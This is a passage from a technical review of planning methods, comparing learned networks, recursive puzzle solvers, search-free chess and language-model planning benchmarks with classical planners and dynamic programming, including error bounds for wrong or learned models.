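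Rewarding valid plans trains the network on its own attempts, as DAgger does, but provides a score instead of the right action. It raised the compact network from 51.9% to about 80% in half a pass through the data, though a full pass took five times as long as ordinary training. Performance on unseen domains stayed at zero. This is compatible with the theory, since training on the network's own mistakes in ten domains provides no examples from other domains. Ten domains and one small network are too little evidence to show that fine-tuning can never transfer.

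Other researchers accept the limit and train a separate network for each domain. PlanGPT, a GPT-2-style network, is trained this way and also has a maximum number of objects per task. *A complementary study on PlanGPT* (Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier, 2026) compared it with the planner Fast Downward on plan cost and running time, and concluded that PlanGPT was no better than a greedy search. Fast Downward needs no training and accepts any PDDL domain whose features it supports.

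### What these networks represent

A network could produce valid plans because it tracks the state after each action, or because it has learned which actions usually follow which. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) looked for evidence of state tracking inside Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. They fine-tuned copies of it on Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks and on a simple delivery domain with aeroplanes. Some copies learned from a planner's plans, some from random sequences of legal actions, and some from random sequences that never returned to an earlier state. Nearly all of the copies' plans for new tasks of the same size were valid.

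The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activations. From the middle layers onward, probes predicted almost perfectly whether a proposed action was legal. They could also detect whether the robot arm was empty, but were much less accurate about which block was on which. The probes could therefore read only part of the state from the networks' activations.

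The results were different when Emami and colleagues examined the probabilities that the networks gave to actions. They stopped each plan at a random step and checked whether the network ranked every legal next action above every illegal one. In Blocksworld, networks trained on random sequences did so in 80% of cases, and those trained on the planner's plans in only 9%. The low figure isn't necessarily a defect, because training on a planner's choices rewards a high probability for the planner's next action, not for legal actions that don't help reach the goal.

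With six to ten blocks, the networks that ranked legal actions best never reached the goal, even though more than half of their plans contained only legal steps. Networks trained on the planner's plans reached it in 59% of tasks with six blocks and 6% with ten, though results varied widely between training runs. Identifying legal actions was not enough to plan, much as in Rover and Briefcase. The probes still worked well on the larger tasks, so a network can contain the relevant information without using it.

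### Small networks that repeat their computation

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a supervised reasoner that writes no text. It takes in a whole puzzle and returns a whole solution. It has 27 million parameters, far fewer than any current language model. It applies the same layers repeatedly, which avoids the depth limit that networks faced on SimpleLogic when they answered immediately.

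HRM has two networks, each with an internal state that holds a list of numbers for every cell of the puzzle. The low-level network updates its state twice, using the puzzle and both states, and then the high-level network updates its state once. HRM runs this cycle twice, and an output layer then converts the high-level state into a complete grid. These six updates make up one segment. HRM runs up to 16 segments, each starting from the final states of the previous one.

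During training, the program compares the grid with the correct solution after every segment and adjusts the weights each time. The network thus learns to improve states it produced itself, which is similar to the idea behind DAgger.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It has a single network of two layers. The puzzle is x, the current answer is y, and z is a working state that holds the reasoning so far:

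```
repeat 16 times:
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            z = network(x, y, z)     # revise the working state
        y = network(y, z)            # revise the answer
    read a complete grid from y
```

This applies the two-layer network 336 times, for 672 layers of computation. Both designs learned from either 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, each with 1,000 rearranged copies, or 1,000 mazes. The test sets were Sudoku-Extreme, with about 423,000 very hard puzzles, and Maze-Hard, with 1,000 mazes on 30×30 grids, each with a shortest path longer than 110 steps.

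| | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, no repetition | 27 million | 0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (maze) | 87.4% | 0% |

The language models DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini scored 0% on both tests. They had no special training for these puzzles, and all three are now well out of date.

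Using four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions to keep the total computation similar, lowered TRM's Sudoku score to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks fit the 1,000 training puzzles too closely. The repetition seems to matter more than HRM's two levels. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that recurrent networks with a single state did about as well as HRM on Sudoku, while a network that made only one pass got more than 30 cells wrong per puzzle.

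Rodrigues and Kang used probes to read facts from HRM's activations, such as whether a row broke the rules, with about 90% accuracy. But removing the directions that the probes relied on hurt performance no more than removing random directions. A fact that a probe can read may therefore play little part in producing the answer. The same caution applies to the probes of Emami and colleagues, who did not test for a causal link.

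### Reasoning or guessing

HRM can solve some of the hardest Sudoku puzzles but still fail on one with a single empty cell. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) tested it on nearly completed grids, where it reached and kept the correct solution only about 75% of the time. In the other cases, it either found the solution early and then changed it, or never found it.

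They also followed individual hard puzzles from segment to segment. On a single puzzle, the error usually stays level for many segments and then drops to zero almost at once. The average error over many puzzles falls smoothly, which makes the improvement look gradual. When the network fails, its internal state often settles at a false fixed point, where the answer is wrong but further updates hardly change the state. In the example that Ren and Liu examined, the wrong grid broke fewer rules than slightly different grids, so the network could not leave it through small improvements.

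They conclude from this that HRM's behavior resembles guessing more than reasoning, and they improved the network by making its guesses better and more varied. Adding partly solved copies of the training puzzles removed the failures on easy grids and raised the Sudoku-Extreme score from 55.0% to 59.9%. The original network reached 73.2% with a majority vote across nine equivalent versions of each test puzzle, made by swapping digits. It reached 64.2% with a vote among ten versions of the network saved during training. All the changes together gave 96.9%.

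Describing HRM as "guessing" overstates the evidence. A random guess at a hard Sudoku almost never succeeds, so HRM must use the constraints to reach its candidate answers. A conventional solver that tries a value, runs into a contradiction and starts again would also jump suddenly to the solution. The experiments do show that HRM has no reliable way to leave a wrong answer. Its failures on easy grids look like distribution shift, since training on easier puzzles eliminated them.

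Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, add search to a trained TRM without changing its weights. If the network's first answer is not accepted, a program writes a tentative digit into a cell where the network's confidence was low and restarts the network. It tries several such digits, then equivalent versions of the puzzle. This raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 86.0% to 99.70% when the network's own scores determined which answer to accept, and to 99.94% when a program checked answers against the rules.

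Shi and colleagues also compared their method with newer language models on 60 puzzles of four other kinds, such as placing lamps to light every square of a grid. Their networks, trained separately for each kind, solved 91.7% on average. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78.3% at its highest reasoning setting but only 33.3% at medium, and Claude Opus 5 solved 75.0%. The language models scored lower than the specialised networks, but they were not trained for each kind of puzzle, and they did far better than the language models that scored zero in 2025.

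### Other grid sizes and other valid answers

Sudoku has the same rules on a 4×4 grid as on a 9×9 one, with smaller boxes and fewer digits, so a network that had learned the general rules should solve the small grids easily. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) trained networks only on 9×9 puzzles and tested them at four sizes. Their design, SE-RRM, treats all digits as interchangeable, so swapping two digits in the puzzle swaps them in the answer. For comparison, they included GPT-OSS-20B, a small open language model from OpenAI, without tools.

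| Puzzles fully solved | 4×4 | 9×9 | 16×16 | 25×25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 0% | 63.5% | cannot run | cannot run |
| TRM with attention | 0% | 71.9% | cannot run | cannot run |
| SE-RRM | 95.5% | 93.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 21.7% | no usable answer | no usable answer |

HRM filled in only 29% of the empty cells correctly on the small grids, where random digits would get 25%. HRM and TRM cannot run on the larger grids because they have no internal representation for symbols beyond 9. SE-RRM accepts the new symbols and filled in 52% of the empty cells correctly at 16×16, far above chance, but it completed none of the 216 puzzles.

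The language model solved every small grid, so it could apply the rules, but it could not apply them reliably on longer problems. The trained networks did much better than the language model on puzzles of the size they were trained on, but two of the three solved none when the size changed. A backtracking solver needs no training for any size, although it can run out of time. The 25×25 test contained 42 puzzles because the solver Z3 had solved only 42 of the original 100.

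Mazes are harder to score than Sudoku puzzles because a maze can have several shortest paths, while a proper Sudoku has exactly one solution. For example, if the start and goal are at opposite corners of an open two-by-two block, going round either way takes two steps. The usual Maze-Hard score compares every cell with one reference path, so it can mark a correct route as wrong.

The reference paths also affect training. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) point out in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* that the search program that generated these paths used a fixed rule to choose between equally short routes. TRM's training code added rotated and reflected copies of each maze and its path, and a reflected path can break that rule. In their tests, TRM scored 84.6% without the extra copies and 11.7% with them. When they recomputed the path for every copy, the best saved version of each training run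 averaged 94.5%, compared with the published 85.3%. Some of TRM's apparent weakness at finding routes was therefore a failure to reproduce an arbitrary choice. Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting any shortest path, and their ordinary TRM scored 91.6% by that standard.

Glass and colleagues also found that TRM's Sudoku score depends on when training stops. Its best saved versions averaged 88.3%, but the average fell to 77.3% by the end of training, while accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising. At the end of training, their simplified network, STRM, scored 91.2% when it ran 16 segments and 96.7% when it ran 64.

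### Chess without search

Chess provides the strongest case that a trained network can make good decisions without searching, because there are far too many positions to memorise and the best programs all look ahead. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of this search a network could replace.

Researchers took 10 million games between people on the website Lichess and had the chess program Stockfish 16 assess every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken a single processor about 8,900 days. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To play, a program lists the legal moves, the network estimates the value of each, and the program picks the move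 with the highest estimate, without considering the opponent's reply.

This set-up avoids some of the problems with imitation. The network learned the values of bad moves as well as good ones, in positions reached by ordinary players, so a mistake is less likely to take it outside its training data. It also can't make an illegal move, because the program supplies the list of legal moves.

The network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required it to find the whole sequence of moves. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorization cannot explain its score on the puzzles.

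It was less impressive against other programs. The ratings below come from a tournament between the programs and are not comparable with ratings from games against people.

| | Searches ahead | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Stockfish's estimates | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
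| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Stockfish, which supplied the training data, was rated 412 points higher than the network trained to imitate it. By the standard rating formula, the network would score about one point in every twelve games against Stockfish. Comparing the same network with and without search isolates the effect of search better. Search adds 478 points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's.

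Some of the network's limits come from its data. Its only input is the current position, so it cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. Ruoss and colleagues needed a workaround for this. They also labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves away it was. Those labels don't distinguish quick wins from slow ones, so a network trained on them could delay checkmate in a game it is certain to win.

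The larger networks played better, but Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the remaining gap may take a different architecture or better training rather than even larger networks. At about the same time, the Leela project published a report on ChessFormer, a transformer designed for chess, and compared it with these networks. Leela's older value network had already outplayed Ruoss and colleagues' networks without search, so a network that does not look ahead can exceed their rating of 2299.

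## What explicit models guarantee and how they fail

Stockfish plays better than the network trained on its estimates because it searches ahead through the moves that the rules of chess allow. Planners and dynamic programming extend this approach to any fully described problem. Their answers come with a guarantee that trained networks lack, but only for the problem as described.

### How a planner searches

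A planner begins with the starting state, finds the actions whose preconditions hold, and computes the state that each would produce. In the delivery from Paris to London, the truck can load the package or drive away. The planner decides which state to examine next using a heuristic, a quick estimate of the number of steps left.

*The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes FF, the most successful automatic planner at a competition in 2000. FF estimates how many actions are still needed by using the easier version of the task described earlier, in which actions never delete facts. It starts with a list of the facts in the current state and keeps adding every fact that an applicable action would add, until all the goals are on the list. Then it works back from the goals, picks an action to supply each missing fact, and counts the actions.

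In the delivery task, the first round adds "package in truck" and "truck in London", and the second adds "package in London". Unloading the package in London requires both first-round facts. Loading supplies one and driving supplies the other, so the estimate is three steps.

| State | Estimated steps left |
|---|---|
| Start | 3 |
| After loading the package | 2 |
| After loading and driving | 1 |
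| After driving without the package | Goal unreachable |

In the last state, the truck is in London with no road back, so it can never pick up the package. If a goal can't be reached even when facts never disappear, it can't be reached in the real task either, so the planner can safely discard the state.

The estimate is quick to compute because actions that delete nothing can't interfere with each other, and FF never has to undo a choice. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard even in this simplified task, as *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) notes, so FF uses one that may be longer. The earlier planner HSP used a cruder estimate that adds up the steps for each goal separately. If a loaded truck has to deliver two packages to London, HSP counts the drive twice and gets four steps, while FF counts it once and gets the correct answer, three.

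FF moves to a state with a lower estimate whenever it finds one, and it never goes back. If this leads to a dead end that the estimate did not reveal, FF starts again with a slower but complete search. A poor estimate can therefore waste time or produce a longer plan, but it can't make a plan invalid, because FF applies each action in full when it moves between states, including the negative effects, and stops only when the goals hold.

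The estimates are often good. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, compared an estimate like HSP's with the true length of the shortest plan in three domains. The rank correlation averaged 0.93, against 0.40 for a network they designed and trained to predict difficulty. All the tasks were small enough to solve by exhaustive search, so the result may not hold for large ones.

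### How dynamic programming solves an MDP

Dynamic programming solves an MDP by computing the value of each state, which is the expected total reward from that state on under the best policy. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later.

The Bellman equation defines the value of a state s through the values of the states that may follow it:

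V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. P is the probability of reaching s′, and r is the immediate reward.

Take a machine that is either good or worn, with a gauge that shows which. Running it for a week earns 1 if it is good and 0.5 if it is worn. A good machine that runs for a week has a 20% chance of becoming worn. A service earns nothing that week but makes the machine good again. Value iteration, a standard way to solve the equation, starts with a value of zero for both states and computes the right-hand side again and again. With γ = 0.9, it gives these values:

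| Sweep | Good machine | Worn machine | Best action if worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Run |
| 2 | 1.81 | 0.95 | Run |
| 3 | 2.47 | 1.63 | Service |
| Limit | 8.47 | 7.63 | Service |

In the first sweep, the calculation covers only one week, so running the worn machine seems better than servicing it. By the third, it covers enough weeks for a service to recover its cost.

Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the equation has exactly one solution. Taking the best action in every state then gives a policy that no other policy, even one that uses the full history, can beat from any starting state. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In this example, 66 sweeps are enough to bring every value within 0.01 of the solution. With γ = 0.99, the values can be as high as 100, and the same precision can take about 900 sweeps.

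### What the guarantee covers

These results are theorems about the written description. Any plan FF returns reaches the goal in the world the PDDL files describe. If value iteration runs to the end, its policy has the highest expected reward under the probabilities somebody entered. Whether the real truck arrives or the real machine earns that much depends on how well the description matches reality.

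Najafi and Mirzaei (2026), in *Optimal Sequential Decision-Making for Error Propagation Mitigation in Digital Twins*, studied when to correct a digital twin, a virtual copy of a physical system that can drift away from the original. They modeled the problem first as an MDP with four error conditions, then as a POMDP in which a classifier identifies the condition, sometimes incorrectly. In simulations, the POMDP policy achieved about 95% of the performance of a policy given the true condition. The simulations used the same kind of transition probabilities that were used to calculate the policies, so they measure how much performance is lost to imperfect observation if those probabilities are right, but don't test whether the probabilities are right.

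### A wrong number in the model

Suppose the operator in the alarm example enters a false-alarm rate of 20%, but the true rate is 50%. Of 1,000 machines, 90 faulty and 450 sound ones then set off the alarm, so the probability of a fault after an alarm is 90 in 540, or 1/6. Leaving such a machine alone costs 16.7 on average, less than the 20 for a repair, so the operator should wait. Using the entered rate of 20%, however, the method calculates a probability of 1/3 and selects the repair.

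The calculated cost of this policy is 6.4 per machine, but the true cost is 11.8, which is higher than the cost of never repairing anything (10). Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

A wrong number matters only if it changes the decision. In this example, repairing after an alarm is the right policy as long as the true false-alarm rate is below 40%. The operator can also detect the error, because the model implies that 27% of machines will set off the alarm, but 54% do. The decision calculation does not include this comparison, so someone has to make it separately.

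### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, gives a general limit on how far a policy's value V̂ in a wrong model can be from its value V in the real process. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, so that no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Let ε_R be the largest error in any state's expected reward, and let ε_T be the largest error in the transition probabilities from any state, measured by summing the absolute differences over all next states. If the model moves one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another, ε_T is 0.02.

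The derivation, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out in full, writes both values with the Bellman equation for a fixed policy and subtracts one from the other:

V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

R and P are the true expected rewards and transition probabilities under the policy, and R̂ and P̂ are the model's. Each of the three terms has a limit:

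- The reward term is at most ε_R.
- In the transition term, the differences P − P̂ add up to zero, so subtracting the same constant from every V(s′) changes nothing. If the constant is the midpoint of the possible values, no entry is further than 1/(2(1 − γ)) from zero. The term is then at most γε_T / (2(1 − γ)).
- The last term is an average of the same gap one step later. If D is the largest gap in any state, it is at most γD.

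Together these give D ≤ ε_R + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)) + γD. Solving for D gives the lemma:

D ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The bound loosens quickly as the horizon grows because the last denominator contains a square. With correct rewards and ε_T = 0.02, the bound is 0.9 out of a maximum value of 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.99, it is 99 out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing. An error of 0.02 in the rewards would add only 2 out of 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also concludes that reward errors matter less than transition errors.

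The lemma overstates the worst case, because the derivation lets the same one percentage point of probability go wrong at every step without limit, until more than all of it is wrong. Lobel and Parr kept track of how much the two sets of probabilities still overlap after each step, and this gave a tighter bound:

D ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

For the same transition error, this bound is 0.83 out of 10 and 49.7 out of 100. No smaller bound is possible, because the error can equal this one. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 at every step forever, but in the model it has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step. With γ = 0.99, the machine's true value is 100 and its value in the model is 50.3.

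The value of a policy chosen with the wrong model can fall short of the best policy's value by up to twice the bound, since the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. Both results are worst cases, and the real loss can be zero, as it is for the alarm when the false-alarm rate is 30%.

### Planning for the worst case

Robust optimisation replaces each uncertain number with a range and picks the policy whose worst result within those ranges is best. Grand-Clément describes building the ranges from confidence intervals around the observed frequencies, with wider ranges for transitions that appear less often in the data.

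If the operator knows only that the false-alarm rate is between 20% and 50%, repairing after every alarm costs between 6.4 and 11.8 per machine. Never repairing costs 10 whatever the rate, so the robust choice, the one with the lowest worst-case cost, is to ignore the alarm. This protects the operator from a loss of 1.8 if the rate is 50% but gives up a saving of 3.6 if the rate is 20%. The protection also disappears if the true rate lies outside the range.

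Robust methods need more computation too. If the uncertain probabilities can vary independently from state to state, an adapted version of value iteration still works, but the worst case then combines the most harmful values in every state, which may be far too pessimistic. Ranges that link states can be more realistic, but they can make the problem intractable. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a proof that even evaluating one fixed policy is NP-hard for general sets of linear constraints.

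### Too many states

A description with n yes-or-no facts allows up to 2ⁿ states, so each added fact can double the number. In the earlier task with five trucks and ten cities, each package can be in any of 15 places, so adding one package multiplies the number of states by 15 but adds only a line or two to the PDDL file.

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even in the simple form of planning that FF handles. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, including the satisfiability problems discussed earlier. Bylander's result applies when every action refers to particular objects. Planning can be harder still when actions are described with variables, such as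 a "drive" action for any truck and any two cities, because these descriptions are more compact.

The proof concerns the worst case. Hoffmann and Nebel point out that in almost all benchmark domains of their time, a suitable method could find a valid plan in polynomial time, though not necessarily the shortest one. A planner may therefore solve a task with hundreds of objects in seconds but fail on a smaller one, so the size of a task's description is a poor guide to whether the planner will solve it.

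MDPs grow in the same way. The number of operations in one sweep of value iteration is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. A workshop with 20 machines, each good or worn, has about a million states, so a sweep can take about 10¹² operations per action. With 30 machines, it can take about 10¹⁸ per action. POMDPs are harder to solve because the number of possible beliefs is infinite. Najafi and Mirzaei computed values only for a sample of beliefs, which gives an approximate policy.

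When a planner times out, the user usually sees a message that it found no plan within the limit or ran out of memory. The message is the same whether no plan exists or the planner would have found one in another minute. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, the strongest planner left 126 of 360 tasks unsolved after 30 minutes with 8 GiB of memory.

One response is to simplify the state description, for example by recording how many machines are worn but not which ones. For 20 identical machines, this reduces about a million states to 21. But if the machines differ, the smaller model has the wrong transition probabilities, and the simulation lemma's error bound applies to it.

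### What nobody wrote down

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the *frame problem* in 1969. A logical description of an action has to state both what changes and what stays the same. For example, a description of driving a truck to London has to state that this does not move the other trucks, unload the packages or change the colour of the warehouse. With 10 actions and 100 facts, stating what stays the same could take close to 1,000 extra statements.

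Planning languages avoid the extra statements by assuming that any fact an action's effects do not mention stays the same. This keeps descriptions short, but when the author forgets an effect, the fact it should have changed stays the same in the model. If the author leaves out fuel, the truck in the model can drive forever. If the "load" action adds "package in truck" but the author forgets to delete "package in Paris", a second truck can load the same package. A validator will accept plans that depend on either mistake because it replays them with the same description.

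The *qualification problem*, also due to McCarthy, is that the list of an action's preconditions has no natural end. The "drive" action in the example requires only that the truck is in Paris and that a road leads to London. A real truck also needs fuel, a driver, customs papers, inflated tyres and a place on a train or ferry across the Channel. Adding more conditions can also cause failures, because PDDL treats any unlisted fact as false. If "drive" requires an open tunnel and nobody has listed the tunnel as open, the planner will find no plan.

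A model can also leave out actions. In the alarm example, taking a second reading before deciding lowered the expected cost from 20 to 12, but a solver can't recommend a second reading unless the model includes it as an action. More computing time doesn't fix any of these omissions, because the solver searches only within the model.

### Models learned from data

Researchers often train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, instead of writing down how actions work. An algorithm then plans with these predictions. This avoids some omissions, since the data may reflect effects that nobody thought to describe, but the predictions contain errors.

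To look several steps ahead, the planner feeds each predicted state back into the network, so errors accumulate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the accumulated error. If each prediction adds an error of at most ε and each step multiplies the existing error by at most L, the error after H steps is at most ε(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)). With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is 0.5 if L is 1 and 11.6 if L is 1.1. If L is 0.9, the bound never exceeds 0.1, regardless of the number of steps.

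Measured errors vary in the same way. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), one learned model, MoSim, was accurate over short periods, but its error grew exponentially with the number of steps. Three other models' errors grew much less. On a task with a spinning object, errors fell over time, probably because the object came to rest.

Planning adds a further problem because the planner searches for the actions with the best predicted results. An action can look good because it is good or because the model overestimates its result, and a longer search finds more of both. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for a simple case. If N plans are equally good and their predicted scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the best-looking plan's score will be too high by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average, which is 3.4σ for 300 plans and 4.3σ for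 9,000.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, observed this effect in a task where an agent has to pass through a door in a wall. The planner tried 300 action sequences per round, kept the 30 with the best predicted results, and drew the next round's sequences from a distribution fitted to them. On 148 problems, they carried out the current plan after each round. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted results kept improving. The plan from round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

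They traced the failures to the training data. In the video frames, the agent moved twice as far per unit of action as the stored positions indicated. The network had learned both versions, and the planner found actions that exploited the contradiction. Correcting the data was among the most effective of the remedies they tested:

| Remedy on the Wall task | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (30 rounds) | 39% |
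| Stopping the search early | 56% |
| Penalising plans on which five networks disagree | 61% |
| Checking actions against the predicted states | 76% |
| Correcting the training data with the simulator | 82% |
| Short searches, with a second plan if the first fails | 88% |

The check in the fourth row uses a small extra network to infer the actions from the predicted states and penalises plans whose actions do not match the inferred ones. It added at most 3.1% to the planning time. But it did not significantly improve planners that rarely lost a solution they had found, and in one such case the success rate fell from 67% to 52%.

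Seven of the 13 combinations of learned model, task and planner stopped solving between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point. The other six stopped solving at most 8%.

Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal that a learned score is unreliable for planning. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested planners that use such a score in place of the true reward. On a drawer task, the scorer was right on 88% of held-out examples, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. Held-out examples come from the same source as the training data, while a planner may propose actions unlike any in that data. An imitation network's error rate on expert data is misleading for much the same reason.

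More search can still be the right response to a failure. To tell whether the search or the model was at fault, Jia and colleagues took a solution known to work and scored it with the planner's own predictions. If it scored better than every plan the planner had tried, the search had missed a good plan. Otherwise, the model had scored a bad plan at least as well as a good one. In a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, 17 of 20 failures in one set were failures of search. In a set of robot-arm tasks called Metaworld, the known solution never scored better than the best plan the planner had tried. Averaging the actions of similar demonstrations solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, while using the model to choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

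### Short predictions and replanning

Predicting only a few steps ahead limits accumulated error. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) start each prediction from a state the system has actually visited, run the learned model for k steps, and train a policy on the results. In their bounds, the model-error term grows with k/(1 − γ) instead of γ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and five steps, it is about 20 times smaller. Taken literally, their first bound for this method is still best when the model is not used at all. Short predictions improve the bound only in a second version, which uses the model's measured error on new policies, and only if that error is low enough.

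A planner that uses short predictions can't take account of anything that happens later. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that an accurate short prediction does not show that a long-term safety condition holds. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured the effect on 16 robot-arm tasks by replacing the learned model with the simulator, which makes no errors. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought the arm and objects closest to a target. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% when it was twenty steps away. Moving closer to the target doesn't always help, because a robot may first have to move its gripper away from it to pick something up.

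Replanning means carrying out the first part of a plan, observing the result and planning again. It can correct for prediction errors and some omissions. If a road is closed, for example, the planner can remove it from its list of roads and look for another route. However, each new plan takes more computation, and replanning helps only if the observation reveals the problem while there is still time to fix it.

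Replanning also can't make up for predictions that stop too soon. When Alrasheed and colleagues tested the learned model on distant goals, replanning raised success only from 23% to 30%. Predicting all the way to the goal raised it to 47% but required more computation at every step. Intermediate targets five steps apart raised it to 76%, but the targets came from an expert's solution to the same task.

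## Planning tests of language models and classical planners

Language models went from failing at simple planning tasks before 2025 to rivalling the best planners in 2026. Papers from the same year can still seem to contradict each other, because their tests differ in the size of the tasks and the names used in them.

### PlanBench

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is the benchmark behind most of the early findings. Its main domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand picks up, puts down and stacks blocks one at a time until they match a goal. The standard set has 600 tasks with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. Each prompt explains the rules in English, shows one solved task and gives a new one. A program translates the model's answer into formal notation so that a validator can check it.

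PlanBench also includes questions about plans. An updated version of the paper gives results for two OpenAI models, InstructGPT-3 and the later GPT-4:

| Blocksworld task | InstructGPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a plan | 6.8% | 34.3% |
| Find the cheapest plan | 5.8% | 33.0% |
| Check a plan and explain any fault | 12.0% | 58.6% |
| Predict the state after a series of actions | 0.6% | 31.8% |
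| Find a new plan after an unexpected change | 6.6% | 48.1% |
| Solve the example again, with its goals in a different order | 77.8% | 76.8% |

The task in the last row requires only copying the plan from the example. InstructGPT-3 did this as well as GPT-4, but it correctly predicted the effects of a series of actions in only 4 of 600 cases. GPT-4 predicted the effects much better, but still got the resulting state wrong about two times in three. A planner that can't predict the effects of its actions will often fail.

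### Retrieval or reasoning

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argued that such successes come from memory. A network trained to continue text rebuilds likely answers from its training text, which Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. A correct answer doesn't show that the network reasoned, because it can solve a familiar puzzle from memory, like a job candidate who has studied a list of interview questions.

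Replacing the names in a task with meaningless ones can help to show whether a system is planning or relying on remembered text. The change doesn't make the task harder for a planner, but it removes the cues that recall depends on.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported how the leading language models of the time did on this test. The best of them, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks, but none solved even 5% of the same tasks with disguised names. Given one solved example, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the ordinary tasks but only 4.3% of the disguised ones. With no example, it solved only one disguised task in 600. Telling GPT-4 what the disguised names stood for raised its score only to 10%.

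A drop in accuracy alone doesn't prove retrieval, because people also make more mistakes with meaningless names, and a system could reason but confuse the symbols more often. But accuracy fell almost to zero, and a translation hardly improved it, which is much harder to reconcile with a general ability to plan. Kambhampati's argument was therefore strong for the language models of early 2024.

Kambhampati was also sceptical of the usual remedies. Fine-tuning on solved tasks may raise scores, but Kambhampati argued that it only gives the network more to retrieve. Asking a language model to check its own plans made results worse in two studies from Kambhampati's group, because the model accepted faulty plans and rejected valid ones. When a person keeps asking for another attempt until the plan is right, the person is selecting the plan. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues concluded in *LLMs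 Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models can neither plan nor check plans on their own, but can supply ideas and knowledge to a system that checks the plans.

### The first reasoning models

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from September 2024, did not fit this pattern. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 52.8% of the disguised ones. They also made a new disguise from random strings, in case the original was in the model's training data, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of those tasks. The new version used PDDL instead of English, so the new names may not explain the whole drop from 52.8%.

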